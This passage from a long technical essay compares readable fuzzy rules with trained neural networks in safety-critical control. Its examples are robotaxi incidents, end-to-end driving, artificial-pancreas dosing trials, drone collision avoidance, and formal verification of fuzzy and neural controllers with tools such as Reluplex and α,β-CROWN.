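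Roadworks have caused more trouble. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that three taxis had entered one active closure near Burlingame, even though Waymo had taken corrective action after similar incidents in May. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. The favourable crash rates don't address the department's concern, because the benchmark used for comparison excludes freeways.

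Another federal investigation concerns a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. According to NHTSA (2026), the child ran out from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries.

The regulator is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, which a person must supervise, recognises when glare or dust has degraded the camera images, and whether it warns the driver. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) links this to an October crash in which a Tesla drove through a freeway closure and seriously injured two police officers. The driver said he was asleep with the system on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active.

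### From pixels to steering in one network

The Tempe investigators could separate perception from logic because Uber's software had a boundary between them, across which it passed labels and positions. End-to-end driving removes this boundary. A single network takes in camera images and outputs steering and speed, or a path for the next few seconds, and training adjusts the whole network together. ALVINN had steered this way on a small scale. In 2016 engineers at Nvidia did it with a convolutional network of about 250,000 weights and roughly 72 hours of recorded driving. In 2024 Tesla said a network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving.

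An end-to-end network can use an ambiguous shape's movement, and anything else that helped in training, without first labelling the shape "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other", so it might have avoided the particular failure in Tempe. But its records consist of images, commands and millions of intermediate numbers. After a crash, an inspector may be unable to tell from them whether the network missed the pedestrian or detected her and failed to brake. Because there is no single rule to correct, engineers have to retrain the network and then check that other behaviour hasn't changed. Some designs add outputs that display detected objects or planned paths. These help, but the network may not use them to compute its steering command, so a correct display doesn't prove that the car is responding to the pedestrian.

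Robot control has moved in the same direction. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and produces movements of the arm. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, started from a model trained on pictures and text from the web. Its developers divided the range of each movement into 256 numbered steps, so that the model could produce movements in the same way as words. If a hand can move 20 centimetres in one direction, each step is about 0.8 millimetres. The web training helped the robot deal with objects that were not in its demonstrations. However, because the instruction, the scene and everything learned from the web can all influence a movement, an inspector has far more possible causes to consider.

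Newer driving models, such as Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 from 2025, output a short explanation along with the planned path. An explanation such as "slow down for the cyclist ahead" is easy to read, but it may leave out something the path depends on, as the written reasoning of language models can.

### Opacity against accuracy

People who distrust opaque perception argue that nobody can list its failures in advance, so the first sign of a fault may be an accident. Crash statistics are available only after the cars have driven the miles, and any new release can introduce a fault, as happened with the school buses. Every taxi with the same software can also misread a closed lane in the same way, whereas a human driver's mistake is confined to one car. Three of Waymo's taxis entered the same closure. A regulator who can't inspect the cause has to rely on the company's assurance that retraining has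 removed it.

The opposing argument is that injuries count whether or not anyone can explain them. Suppose a fully readable driving system had half as many injury crashes as human drivers. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, it would have been in about 512 injury crashes, roughly 330 more than Waymo's cars. Being able to explain the extra crashes would do little for the people hurt in them. On this view, insisting on readable rules could keep a safer machine off the road.

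Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that such a trade-off often does not exist, because readable models can match opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful, named quantities. That is plausible for a loan application or a boiler. Pixels are not meaningful, named quantities, and nobody has built a readable vision system good enough to drive a taxi through a city. The crash figures therefore compare a partly opaque system with human drivers, whose perception is not readable either.

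## From 2013: fuzzy and neural controllers given the same job

Insulin dosing allows a fairer comparison of readable rules and trained networks than city driving does. The controller works from one named quantity, the level of glucose in the body, and trials have used both fuzzy rules and neural networks to dose people. Mistakes are also dangerous, because an overdose of insulin can kill.

### A pump that can't remove insulin

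People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they inject it or wear a pump. They usually aim to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and trials report the share of time spent within these limits as "time in range". Low glucose (hypoglycaemia) can cause confusion and, in severe cases, loss of consciousness or death. Glucose that stays too high damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years.

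An artificial pancreas automates insulin dosing. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The plant in this closed loop is the patient's body, which responds slowly. *Coming of age* (Thabit and Hovorka, 2016) reports a lag of 5 to 15 minutes between glucose levels in the blood and in the fluid that the sensor measures. Injected insulin peaks in the blood after half an hour to two hours and works for three to five hours. A person's need for insulin can also vary from a third to three times the planned amount.

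Suppose one unit of insulin eventually lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the target is 110 and the sensor reads 210. The right correction is 2 units. Five minutes later the reading has hardly changed, so a controller that uses only the current reading gives another 2 units. Within half an hour it has given 12 units, enough to lower glucose by 600 mg/dL when the patient started at 210. The pump can stop delivering insulin, but it can't remove the excess. Delay caused the same kind of trouble in the stirred tank of the 1970s, where a mistake affected only the temperature of the liquid.

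Controllers therefore track the insulin that is still working, called insulin on board. Thabit and Hovorka report that many also have a safety module, which caps the insulin on board or the delivery rate, or stops delivery when glucose is low or falling.

Meals are the hardest part, because food raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it. In a hybrid closed loop, the patient tells the pump about each meal and takes a dose beforehand. A fully closed loop has to detect the meal from the sensor readings.

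### How MD-Logic calculates a dose

Insulin pumps use three main kinds of algorithm: PID control, model-predictive control and fuzzy logic. Fuzzy logic is the least common, according to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*. Engineers and doctors at Schneider Children's Medical Center in Israel developed the best-known fuzzy version, MD-Logic. In *MD-Logic Artificial Pancreas System*, Atlas, Nimri and colleagues (2010) describe a rule base they wrote with the medical staff. Its four inputs are the past and predicted glucose trends and the current and predicted glucose levels. Each rule gives a percentage change in the steady background insulin and a percentage of a calculated correction dose.

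Because the conclusions are percentages, the same rules can serve patients with very different needs. Each patient's background rate and response to insulin come from several days of home records. A second module then adjusts the recommendation to reach a target level, accounting for earlier doses and for limits based on how long insulin acts.

Here is a simplified case with invented numbers. The patient's background rate is 1 unit an hour and the full correction is 2 units. A rule for "high and rising" fires with strength 0.6 and calls for 50 per cent more background insulin and 80 per cent of the correction. A rule for "high and steady" fires with strength 0.4 and calls for no change in the background and 40 per cent of the correction. The weighted averages are

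background: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30 per cent more, or 1.3 units an hour

correction: 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64 per cent of 2 units, or 1.28 units.

If 0.5 units from an earlier dose are still working, the second module might reduce the correction to 0.78 units. A doctor can follow this calculation and dispute it.

Doctors can also tune such a controller without rewriting its rules. In *Proposed Clinical Application for Tuning Fuzzy Logic Controller of Artificial Pancreas*, Mauseth, Wang and colleagues (2010) proposed a "personalization factor" for another fuzzy controller, because doctors already adjust insulin to each patient's habits and fear of hypoglycaemia. *An overview of advancements in closed-loop artificial pancreas system* (Dermawan and Purbayanto, 2022) explains that this controller's rules use the glucose level, its rate of change and its acceleration.

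Atlas and colleagues first tried MD-Logic on seven adults in 14 sessions at the hospital. A diabetes specialist had to approve every dose and approved them all, so the doses looked reasonable to a specialist. But this was hardly an independent check, because the rules came from specialists at the same hospital. During two 24-hour sessions, no reading fell below 70 mg/dL, compared with 15.3 per cent when the same two people managed their own insulin at home. But 27 per cent of readings were above 180, up from 14.2 per cent at home, so time in range barely changed (73 per cent against 70.5). In two of the shorter sessions, glucose briefly dropped to between 62 and 65, and the doctor gave the patients sugar.

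### From a diabetes camp to a commercial pump

MD-Logic became known through a trial at diabetes camps in three countries, reported in *Nocturnal glucose control with an artificial pancreas at a diabetes camp* (2013). Fifty-six children and adolescents spent one night with MD-Logic and one with a sensor-augmented pump, which displays the sensor's readings but leaves dosing to the patient or a carer. There were 7 episodes of glucose below 63 mg/dL lasting at least ten minutes with MD-Logic, and 22 with the sensor-augmented pump. There were no serious adverse events. Glucose also varied less between participants with MD-Logic. The middle half of the group had overnight averages of 116 to 139 mg/dL with MD-Logic, compared with about 106 to 167 with the sensor-augmented pump.

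This is good evidence that automatic dosing helps at night. A sleeping child can't respond to a falling reading, so almost any competent controller would have had an advantage over the ordinary pump. The trial provides little evidence about whether the controller needed to be fuzzy. Night is also the easiest time for a controller because there are no meals or sport, and staff were watching.

Later trials moved to patients' homes. Thabit and Hovorka summarise a six-week study of 24 adolescents and adults, monitored remotely by staff, which again compared MD-Logic with a sensor-augmented pump. Overnight use of MD-Logic cut the time below 70 mg/dL from 5.2 to 2.5 per cent and raised time in range by 11 percentage points. For *Reduced Worries of Hypoglycaemia, High Satisfaction, and Increased Perceived Ease of Use* (2015), Ziegler, Liberman and colleagues gave questionnaires to 59 people before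 and after four nights with the system. Their worry about hypoglycaemia fell from 1.04 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 4, a small change from a low starting point. The paper also describes an alarm for when stopping the insulin would not be enough to prevent a low and the patient has to eat.

MD-Logic reached the market mainly through Medtronic's MiniMed 780G pump, which went on sale in Europe in 2020 and in the United States in 2023. The pump is a hybrid both because the patient still announces meals and because its controller combines a PID algorithm for background insulin with automatic correction doses based on MD-Logic. In 2021 Richard Bergenstal and colleagues compared this design with Medtronic's previous pump in 113 people aged 14 to 29, who used each for twelve weeks. Time in range was 67 per cent with the new design and 63 per cent with the old one, and time below 54 mg/dL was about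 half a per cent with both. One person had a severe hypoglycaemic event while using the new design, but the researchers judged the event unrelated to it. A 2022 Medtronic analysis of 4,120 users found that they spent 76.2 per cent of the time in range and 2.5 per cent below 70 mg/dL, but it had no comparison group.

The fuzzy corrections may account for some of the four extra percentage points. The new design also allowed a lower glucose target and differed in other ways, so the trial can't show how much. Outsiders can't work it out from the rules either, because, as *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* notes, the details of commercial algorithms remain proprietary. Although the rules were designed to be readable, only the company and perhaps its regulators can read them, not the person who depends on the pump.

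### A network trained to copy another controller

The University of Virginia used a neural network quite differently. Its engineers already had a good model-predictive controller, which contains a mathematical model of how the patient's glucose responds to insulin. Every five minutes it searches for the series of future doses with the lowest cost. In a simple version, the cost is

J = Σₖ [ (predicted glucose at step k − target)² + r · (dose at step k)² ]

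where r sets how strongly the controller avoids large doses. Limits on the search rule out negative doses and doses above a maximum. The pump delivers only the first dose in the series, and five minutes later the controller starts again with a new reading. Because the model includes the insulin's delay, the controller can hold back before an overdose shows in the readings.

The search takes a lot of computing for a small pump, and the number of steps it needs varies, which makes battery life hard to predict. Castillo, Pryor and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control*, therefore trained networks to compute the controller's dose directly from the patient's state. The networks learn by imitation, as ALVINN did, but they have a much better source of examples. Pomerleau had to invent views of the road that a competent driver never produced, whereas engineers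 can run the controller on any state and record its answer.

They still have to choose the states well. In ordinary records, common situations greatly outnumber rare ones, so training makes the network accurate where it hardly matters and leaves it poor elsewhere. Castillo and colleagues keep a new example only if it differs enough from every stored one, in the patient's state or in the dose. With invented numbers, and glucose standing in for the whole state, the difference might be

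(difference in glucose / 10 mg/dL)² + (difference in dose / 0.1 units)²

with a threshold of 1. Readings of 150 and 155 that both lead to a dose of 0.1 units differ by only 0.25, so the program discards one of them. Readings of 100 and 105 that lead to doses of 0 and 0.1 differ by 1.25, and it keeps both. The examples therefore cluster where a small change in glucose changes the dose sharply. The method made the trained networks four times as accurate, and two of them received regulatory clearance for clinical testing.

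Castillo and colleagues suggest that such a data set might offer a formal certificate of the quality of the training data. This would be useful, but weaker than a certificate for the doses, because a network can match every stored example closely and still give wrong doses between them. Similarly, the original controller never exceeds its maximum dose because the search excludes such doses, but a network that copies it only approximately might exceed the maximum slightly. Some designs that Castillo and colleagues describe include a projection step, which replaces a forbidden command with the nearest permitted one. The Virginia group's earlier controllers also had a separate module that reduced insulin as the estimated risk of hypoglycaemia rose.

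### The Virginia trials of 2024 and 2025

The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports that 15 adults tested the network in a hotel, spending 20 hours with it and 20 hours with the original controller. The order was random, but participants knew which controller they had, because the trial was open-label according to the registry entry reproduced in Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* reports that glucose was in range 86.1 per cent of the time with the network and 87.5 per cent with the original. It was below 70 mg/dL 1.9 per cent of the time with the network and 1.8 per cent with the original. The network needed a sixth of the computing, and neither controller caused a serious adverse event.

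The engineers wanted a close match because the network was supposed to do the same job with fewer resources. As expected of a copy, it didn't improve the dosing.

Elliott Pryor and colleagues then shrank the network further and tested it in *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025). Six adults used it for a week of ordinary life and their usual treatment for another week. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a systematic review, the usual treatment was a commercial hybrid closed loop, and the new network took up 11 kilobytes, down from about 3,500 for the previous version. On most days the participants did not announce any meals.

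Time in range was 66.4 per cent with the network and 63.3 per cent with usual treatment. Time below 70 mg/dL was also higher with the network, at 1.6 per cent compared with 0.9, or about 23 minutes a day compared with 13. The review says that the outcomes favoured the network, which is fair for average glucose but leaves out this increase. With six people, neither difference means much. There were no serious adverse events, but six people for a week make only 42 days of use, too few to rule out a rate as high as one every two weeks.

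The review also reports that 99 per cent of the network's doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's, with no deviation when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. This is mostly reassuring. If every dose for an hour were too high by that amount, the patient would get 0.38 extra units, enough to lower glucose by 19 mg/dL in someone whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit. The remaining one per cent amounts to about three doses a day, and the size of those deviations matters more than their number. The agreement below 70 is less important than it looks, because the doses that cause a low are usually given an hour or more earlier, when glucose is still normal or high.

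### Detecting a meal

Both methods have been used in these systems for a small perception task, detecting unannounced meals. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes how fuzzy detectors grade the glucose level and its rate of change, combine these grades using rules, and decide from the weighted result whether the person has eaten. In the 2010 pilot, MD-Logic's detector took an average of 23 minutes to detect a meal.

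Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, used a neural network for the same purpose, alongside a model-predictive controller. It took 25.9 minutes to detect a meal and found 83.3 per cent of meals. Its false discovery rate was 16.6 per cent, so about one detection in six was a false alarm that could trigger insulin for a meal nobody had eaten. The two detection times come from different people eating different meals, so the three-minute gap doesn't show that either method is faster. The figures do suggest that neither method avoids the delay in the sensor and the body.

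### Different comparators

The main trials look like this side by side:

| Trial | Controller tested | Compared with | Result (tested against comparator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp, 56 people, one night each | fuzzy | pump without automatic dosing | 7 against 22 low episodes |
| Home, 24 people, six weeks of nights | fuzzy | pump without automatic dosing | 2.5 against 5.2% of time below 70 |
| Hotel, 15 people, 20 hours each | network | the controller it copied | 86.1 against 87.5% in range; 1.9 against 1.8% below 70 |
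| Home, 6 people, one week each | network | commercial automatic systems | 66.4 against 63.3% in range; 1.6 against 0.9% below 70 |

These trials cannot show whether fuzzy or neural control is better, because they used different comparators. The fuzzy controller had to beat a pump with no automatic control, while the networks had to match controllers that were already good. Comparing the commercial pump's 76 per cent in range with the miniature network's 66 per cent would also be misleading, because the pump's users announced their meals and the six adults using the network mostly didn't.

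Even a direct trial may not settle which method is better. Dermawan and Purbayanto describe one in which Pinsker and colleagues compared a model-predictive controller with a PID controller. The model-predictive controller did better, with nearly 75 per cent of the time in range. Steil, who had developed a PID algorithm for insulin, objected that the result couldn't be extended to all PID controllers. His objection was reasonable, because a trial compares two specific controllers, each with its own tuning, and the one that did worse may only have needed better tuning.

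### Small drones in simulation

Fuzzy rules have also steered small drones away from one another, though only in simulation. Cook, Arnett and Cohen (2017) used two layers of protection in *A Fuzzy Logic Approach for Separation Assurance and Collision Avoidance*. A system on the ground redirects one of two drones when they are within about 740 metres of each other and on course to pass within 185 metres in the next two minutes. If that fails, each drone turns away by itself, without any communication, and may have only about two seconds to do so.

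Ordinary rules with sharp cutoffs use the other aircraft's position, heading and time to the crossing point to choose the direction of the turn. A fuzzy controller then sets how fast to turn. In simulated traffic, the onboard layer alone was 99.98 per cent effective at preventing collisions, and both layers together were 100 per cent effective. Cook and colleagues defined a collision cautiously, as coming within 60 metres horizontally and 50 feet vertically.

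They also proved mathematically that the logic always selects the intended action and that the controllers always turn the drone in the correct direction. The proof did not cover whether the turn would be enough. The 0.02 per cent of failures still occurred, evidently because turning the right way isn't enough when there is too little time, or perhaps when a third aircraft is in the way. The simulation also gave every drone the exact positions of the others, which a small camera or radar can't provide. No neural network was tested on the same encounters, and the networks that engineers have trained for collision avoidance in larger aircraft were built for a different task.

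### Equal tuning and unfamiliar conditions

A fuzzy controller and a neural network can compute the same function, so when one outperforms the other on the same plant, the cause is usually the tuning or the data. On the Teesside sinter plant, the fuzzy controller initially performed worse than the conventional controller, but just rescaling its output made it perform slightly better.

The best-known direct comparison of fuzzy and neural control also shows how hard it is to compare them fairly. In 1992 Seong-Gon Kong and Bart Kosko simulated a truck backing up to a loading dock. Their fuzzy controller had 35 handwritten rules, and their network learned by backpropagation. Both parked the truck well, but the network needed far more computing to train. To test robustness, Kong and Kosko deleted rules from the fuzzy controller, which kept working until more than half were gone, and deleted random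 examples from the network's training data. These deletions aren't equivalent, because neighbouring rules partly cover for a missing rule, while a missing example may be redundant if the data contains near-duplicates. The test therefore gives some evidence about each controller's robustness but can't show which is more robust.

It also does not measure tuning effort fairly, since hours spent writing rules are hard to compare with hours of computing. A better test would give both teams the same number of trial runs on the plant, or the same recorded data, and then introduce a condition neither team had prepared for, such as a different load, a different delay or a sensor fault. The MIT reactor experiment came close, with a shared rule structure and tests under degraded conditions, but it had no neural network.

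The Virginia hotel trial solves the problem of equal tuning because the network's dosing strategy was copied from the controller it was compared with. The trial provides much weaker evidence about unfamiliar conditions, since twenty hours of roughly normal routine are unlikely to include a fever, a blocked tube or a sensor that reads 60 mg/dL too high. In such cases the network might dose differently from the controller it copied. Engineers could test these cases first on simulated patients, giving the same faulty readings to a fuzzy controller, a network and a model-predictive controller, all with the same cap on insulin. They would also have to repeat the test without the cap, which could otherwise make a bad dosing rule look as safe as a good one.

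## From 2017: proving how a fuzzy or neural controller behaves

Engineers could test a thousand faulty readings on simulated patients and still miss one that leads to an overdose. Formal verification tries to prevent this by proving mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a given range. Control engineers have long had such proofs for simple controllers, and in the 1990s they extended them to fuzzy controllers.

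### One Lyapunov function for every rule

A ball rolling in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom because friction keeps reducing its energy. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov turned this idea into a general test for stability. If an engineer can find an energy-like quantity, now called a Lyapunov function, that is zero at the target and positive and falling everywhere else, the control loop must settle at the target. The engineer doesn't have to calculate the path it takes.

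In 1992 Kazuo Tanaka and Michio Sugeno published a version of the test for Takagi-Sugeno systems. Each rule describes how the whole closed loop, controller and plant together, would move if that rule alone applied:

x(k+1) = Aᵢ · x(k)

Here x(k) is the list of measurements at step k, given as deviations from the target, and Aᵢ is the matrix (a table of numbers) that belongs to rule i. Tanaka and Sugeno's condition is that a single bowl-shaped function V(x) = xᵀPx, with one matrix P, must fall under every rule:

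V(Aᵢ · x) < V(x) for every rule i and every x except 0

This is enough even though a fuzzy system blends its rules. The blended next state is a weighted average of the states that the separate rules would produce. Because V is shaped like a bowl, its height at that average is never more than the same weighted average of its heights at those states. So V falls under the blend too.

It might seem sufficient for each rule to be stable by itself, with its own Lyapunov function. Two rules show that it isn't:

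- Rule 1: next deviation = present deviation − half the previous one.
- Rule 2: next deviation = −present deviation − half the previous one.

| Rules applied | Deviation at each step |
|---|---|
| Rule 1 only | 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125, 0 |
| Rule 2 only | 1, −1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, 0.25, −0.125, 0 |
| Rules 1 and 2 in turn | 1, 1, −1.5, −2, 2.75, 3.75, −5.125, −7 |

In matrix form, with semicolons separating rows, the rules are A₁ = [1, −0.5; 1, 0] and A₂ = [−1, −0.5; 1, 0]. Their product has an eigenvalue of about −1.87, so when the rules alternate, the deviation changes sign and grows by about 87 per cent every two steps. Checking the rules separately would miss this instability because each is stable on its own. No single Lyapunov function V works for both rules, because if each rule lowered V, alternating them would lower it too.

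The test is stricter than it needs to be. If both rules always had equal weight, for example, this loop would be stable but would still fail the test. The test also gets harder to pass as the number of rules grows. If the plant model has 49 rules and the controller has one to match each, the standard form of the test has 1,225 conditions, and the same P has to satisfy them all.

Researchers have therefore tried using several functions. In *Fuzzy Logic Controller Stability Analysis Using a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Approach*, Arnett, Cook and colleagues review methods that give each region of the input space its own Lyapunov function. These functions are easier to find, but the energy may jump when the loop crosses from one region to the next, and engineers have to show that these jumps don't add up. Other methods use fuzzy logic to blend the functions, which avoids the jumps but may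 be difficult for a Mamdani controller with many regions.

### Asking a solver for a bad case

Arnett and colleagues took a more direct approach, using Microsoft's SMT solver, Z3. An SMT solver takes a set of logical and arithmetical conditions and tries to find values that meet them all or prove that none exist, though it may fail to do either. The team came from the University of Cincinnati, the US Air Force and Wright State University. One member, Brandon Cook, who also worked on the collision-avoidance rules for small drones, had a second post at NASA's Ames Research Center.

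Their plant was a simulated one-metre rod that a motor at its base had to balance upright. The fuzzy controller had 49 rules, for seven grades of angle error and seven grades of its rate of change. To make it manageable for the solver, they used triangular sets that end where their neighbours peak, multiplied the degrees and took a weighted average. The peaks then divide the inputs into 36 rectangles, and within each one the controller reduces to a short formula:

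torque = K₁·e + K₂·r + K₁₂·e·r + K₀

where e is the angle error, r is its rate of change and the K's are constants for that rectangle. Z3 can work with such polynomials, but it can't handle functions like sines and exponentials exactly, so Gaussian fuzzy sets would have caused difficulties.

The first property was that the controller never pushes the wrong way. If the error and its rate are both positive, the torque must be positive, and if both are negative, it must be negative. The engineers used Z3 to search for a counterexample, and it proved that none existed in any of the 36 rectangles. They then planted a bad rule that pushed the rod further over when it was already far off and falling, and Z3 identified the rectangle where the property failed.

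The second property was stability. The proposed Lyapunov function combined the rod's speed ω and its angle θ:

V = ω²/2 + 243 · (1 − cos θ)

The candidate Lyapunov function, V, never rose on a grid of simulated points, but the Z3 solver found points in eight rectangles where it did. The team ran 5,000 more simulations from those rectangles and saw no sign of instability. The result is inconclusive, because another Lyapunov function might have worked.

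A conventional controller in the same study shows how this can happen. Its torque was −113θ − 7.6ω, and its Lyapunov function had 334 in place of 243. Direct calculation from these numbers shows that V rises when the rod leans and is falling further at less than about 0.05 radians per second. The tested speeds ranged from −1.6 to 1.6, so a grid of test points can easily miss such a narrow strip. A standard textbook test shows that the controller still stabilises the rod near the upright position, so the flaw that the simulation missed was in the choice of V, not in the controller.

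### Two cases for each unit

Most modern networks use rectified units, which replace negative sums with zero and leave other sums unchanged. Each unit therefore has two cases, and its formula is linear in each.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and its output is a steering command in degrees that must never exceed 1.5. One rectified unit receives x₁ − x₂, the other receives x₂ − x₁, and the network adds the two units' outputs to give |x₁ − x₂|. The simplest method of checking the limit calculates the range of each value from the ranges of its inputs. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and the total lies between 0 and 2. An upper bound of 2 is too loose to prove the limit, because the method ignores that the two units can't both be active at once.

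Splitting into cases proves that the output always stays within the limit of 1.5. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit gives 0 and the output is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first unit gives 0 and the output is again at most 1.

This takes a moment with two units, but 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Progress since 2017 has come from methods that avoid checking most of them.

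### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a solver for networks of rectified units. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear equations and inequalities. Reluplex first treats each unit's input and output as separate numbers and looks for values that satisfy all the linear conditions. If a unit's output doesn't match its input, the solver corrects one of the two and continues searching. It splits a unit into its two cases only when repeated corrections fail, so it can leave many units unsplit.

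The Stanford group tested Reluplex on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original system looked up its advice in a very large table, and engineers had trained 45 networks of 300 units each as a compact replacement. Each network turns five measurements of the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft into one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*).

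One property was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested. A second property was that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex refuted this for 35 of 36 networks, each time giving a specific encounter as a counterexample. These errors seem more likely to cause needless turns than collisions, and Reluplex found them without a test flight. On a related property, Reluplex ran out of time for four of the 45 networks, so it neither proved nor refuted the property for those four.

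The first of these proofs is narrower than it sounds. It defines "directly ahead" as 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and it limits the speeds of both aircraft. The property also rules out only one bad answer, so a network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy it. Like the proof about the drones' turning direction, this one covers a single decision and does not show that the aircraft will miss each other.

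### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

More than a dozen verifiers now exist, and since 2020 their developers have compared them in an annual competition. Cordeiro and colleagues list α,β-CROWN among the best performers. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how it works and how to apply it to control. (One of them, Huan Zhang, helped to develop it.)

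Instead of solving the network exactly, α,β-CROWN encloses each unit between straight lines. If a unit's sum s can range from −1 to 1, its output is never above the line (s + 1)/2. For the steering example, adding the lines of the two units gives

(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the output is at most 1. The lines give the same result as splitting because they keep the connection between the two units, which plain ranges lose.

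The lines usually leave some slack in larger networks. If the slack is too large, α,β-CROWN splits the range of inputs into smaller boxes, where the lines fit more tightly. It processes tens of thousands of boxes at a time on a graphics processor. It also looks for counterexamples with projected gradient descent, the method that attackers use to build adversarial examples. The result is a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, "unknown".

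The number of inputs matters at least as much as the number of units. Cutting each of two inputs into 100 intervals gives 10,000 boxes, but cutting each of 20,000 pixels in half gives 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰, too many for any computer to check. For images, verifiers therefore split units rather than inputs, and they typically prove only that small changes to one given photograph don't change its label. Camera images pose a similar problem for rule tables, whose size also grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

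For a closed loop, engineers can write the controller, the plant and the Lyapunov function as one long formula. If π(x) is the network's command in state x, and f gives the next state of the plant, the verifier has to show that

V( f(x, π(x)) ) < V(x).

Li and colleagues point out that the verifier works on boxes, but a loop may be stable from only some starting points within a box, and near a corner the state may leave the box. They therefore use the verifier to prove that, for every x in the box, either V(x) is at or above a chosen level, or V falls by a fixed fraction and the next state stays in the box. If this holds, every path that starts in the box with V below that level settles at the target.

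Safety limits need a different function, called a barrier function. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the proof has to show that the function never falls faster than a fixed constant times its current value. In lane keeping, the function could be the car's distance from the edge of the lane. If the constant is one per second, a car 0.5 metres from the edge may approach it at up to 0.5 metres per second, a car 0.1 metres away at up to 0.1 metres per second, and a car at the edge not at all.

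These proofs remain hard to get. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) note in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* that deciding whether a loop is stable is in general NP-hard, even when the controller is a network with a single neuron. This means no known method stays fast on all such problems as they grow. Their own method finds Lyapunov functions for many loops, but it needs a plant described by polynomials.

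Training can make a network easier to verify. The bounds that α,β-CROWN computes change smoothly with the network's weights, so backpropagation can tighten the bounds by adjusting the weights. For a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions, Li and colleagues report that a network trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone.

### A taxiing aircraft with an imperfect camera

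These proofs assume exact measurements, but a camera-based system only estimates them. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) includes the camera's errors in the proof. In its example, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second along a runway that extends 10 metres to either side of the centre line. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from images taken by a wing-mounted camera, and a short formula steers to correct both, much like the two-rule lane-keeping controller.

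A proof about the network itself would have to define every possible view of a runway. Lin and colleagues avoided this by measuring the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator. They then calculated the aircraft's path under the worst errors within chosen bounds, allowing the error to change at each moment. With bounds that covered 99.68 per cent of the measured errors, they proved that an aircraft starting on the centre line stays on the runway for 20 seconds. With bounds that covered 99.7 per cent, the worst errors could steer the aircraft off the runway, although other settings of the same steering formula remained safe.

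The error bounds come from measurements, and the proof does not establish them. If the camera delivers ten images a second, a 20-second run uses 200 images. If the errors are independent, there is a nearly even chance that at least one image falls outside the 99.68 per cent. One large error would not necessarily take the aircraft off the runway, but the guarantee would no longer cover that run. Errors may also be larger on real runways than in simulation, for example in rain or low sun.

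A second example shows that a proof can cover dangerous cases that testing misses. A simulated rover had to avoid obstacles in the dark while its estimate of its own position got steadily worse. Lin and colleagues tested a conventional controller with 10,000 random trials from each starting state, but the trials missed many of the states from which the worst errors led to a collision. They also analysed a neural network trained to copy this controller. The region they couldn't prove safe was larger for the network, partly because the copy was imperfect and partly because the verifier's bounds on it were loose.

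The choice of tool also affects the result. In a simplified version of the task, another verification program, NNV 2.0, marked as unsafe a region 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as their method did for the same network. Their method is limited instead by the size of the grid it calculates on. With 100 points for each of three measurements and for time, the rover's grid had 100 million points, and each further measurement would multiply that by 100.

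### Training, proof and repair in StarCraft II

The fullest example of formal verification for fuzzy rules comes from the computer game StarCraft II. In *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* (2023), Ernest, Arnett and Phillips trained a genetic fuzzy tree, checked it against written requirements and repaired the faults. Ernest and Arnett had earlier worked with other colleagues on a drone controller of the same kind, in *Formal Verification of a Genetic Fuzzy System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Navigation* (2020). In the StarCraft II scenario, six soldiers, a flying medic and a tank face 16 fast attackers that fight at close range. The tank's shells also hurt friendly soldiers near the target.

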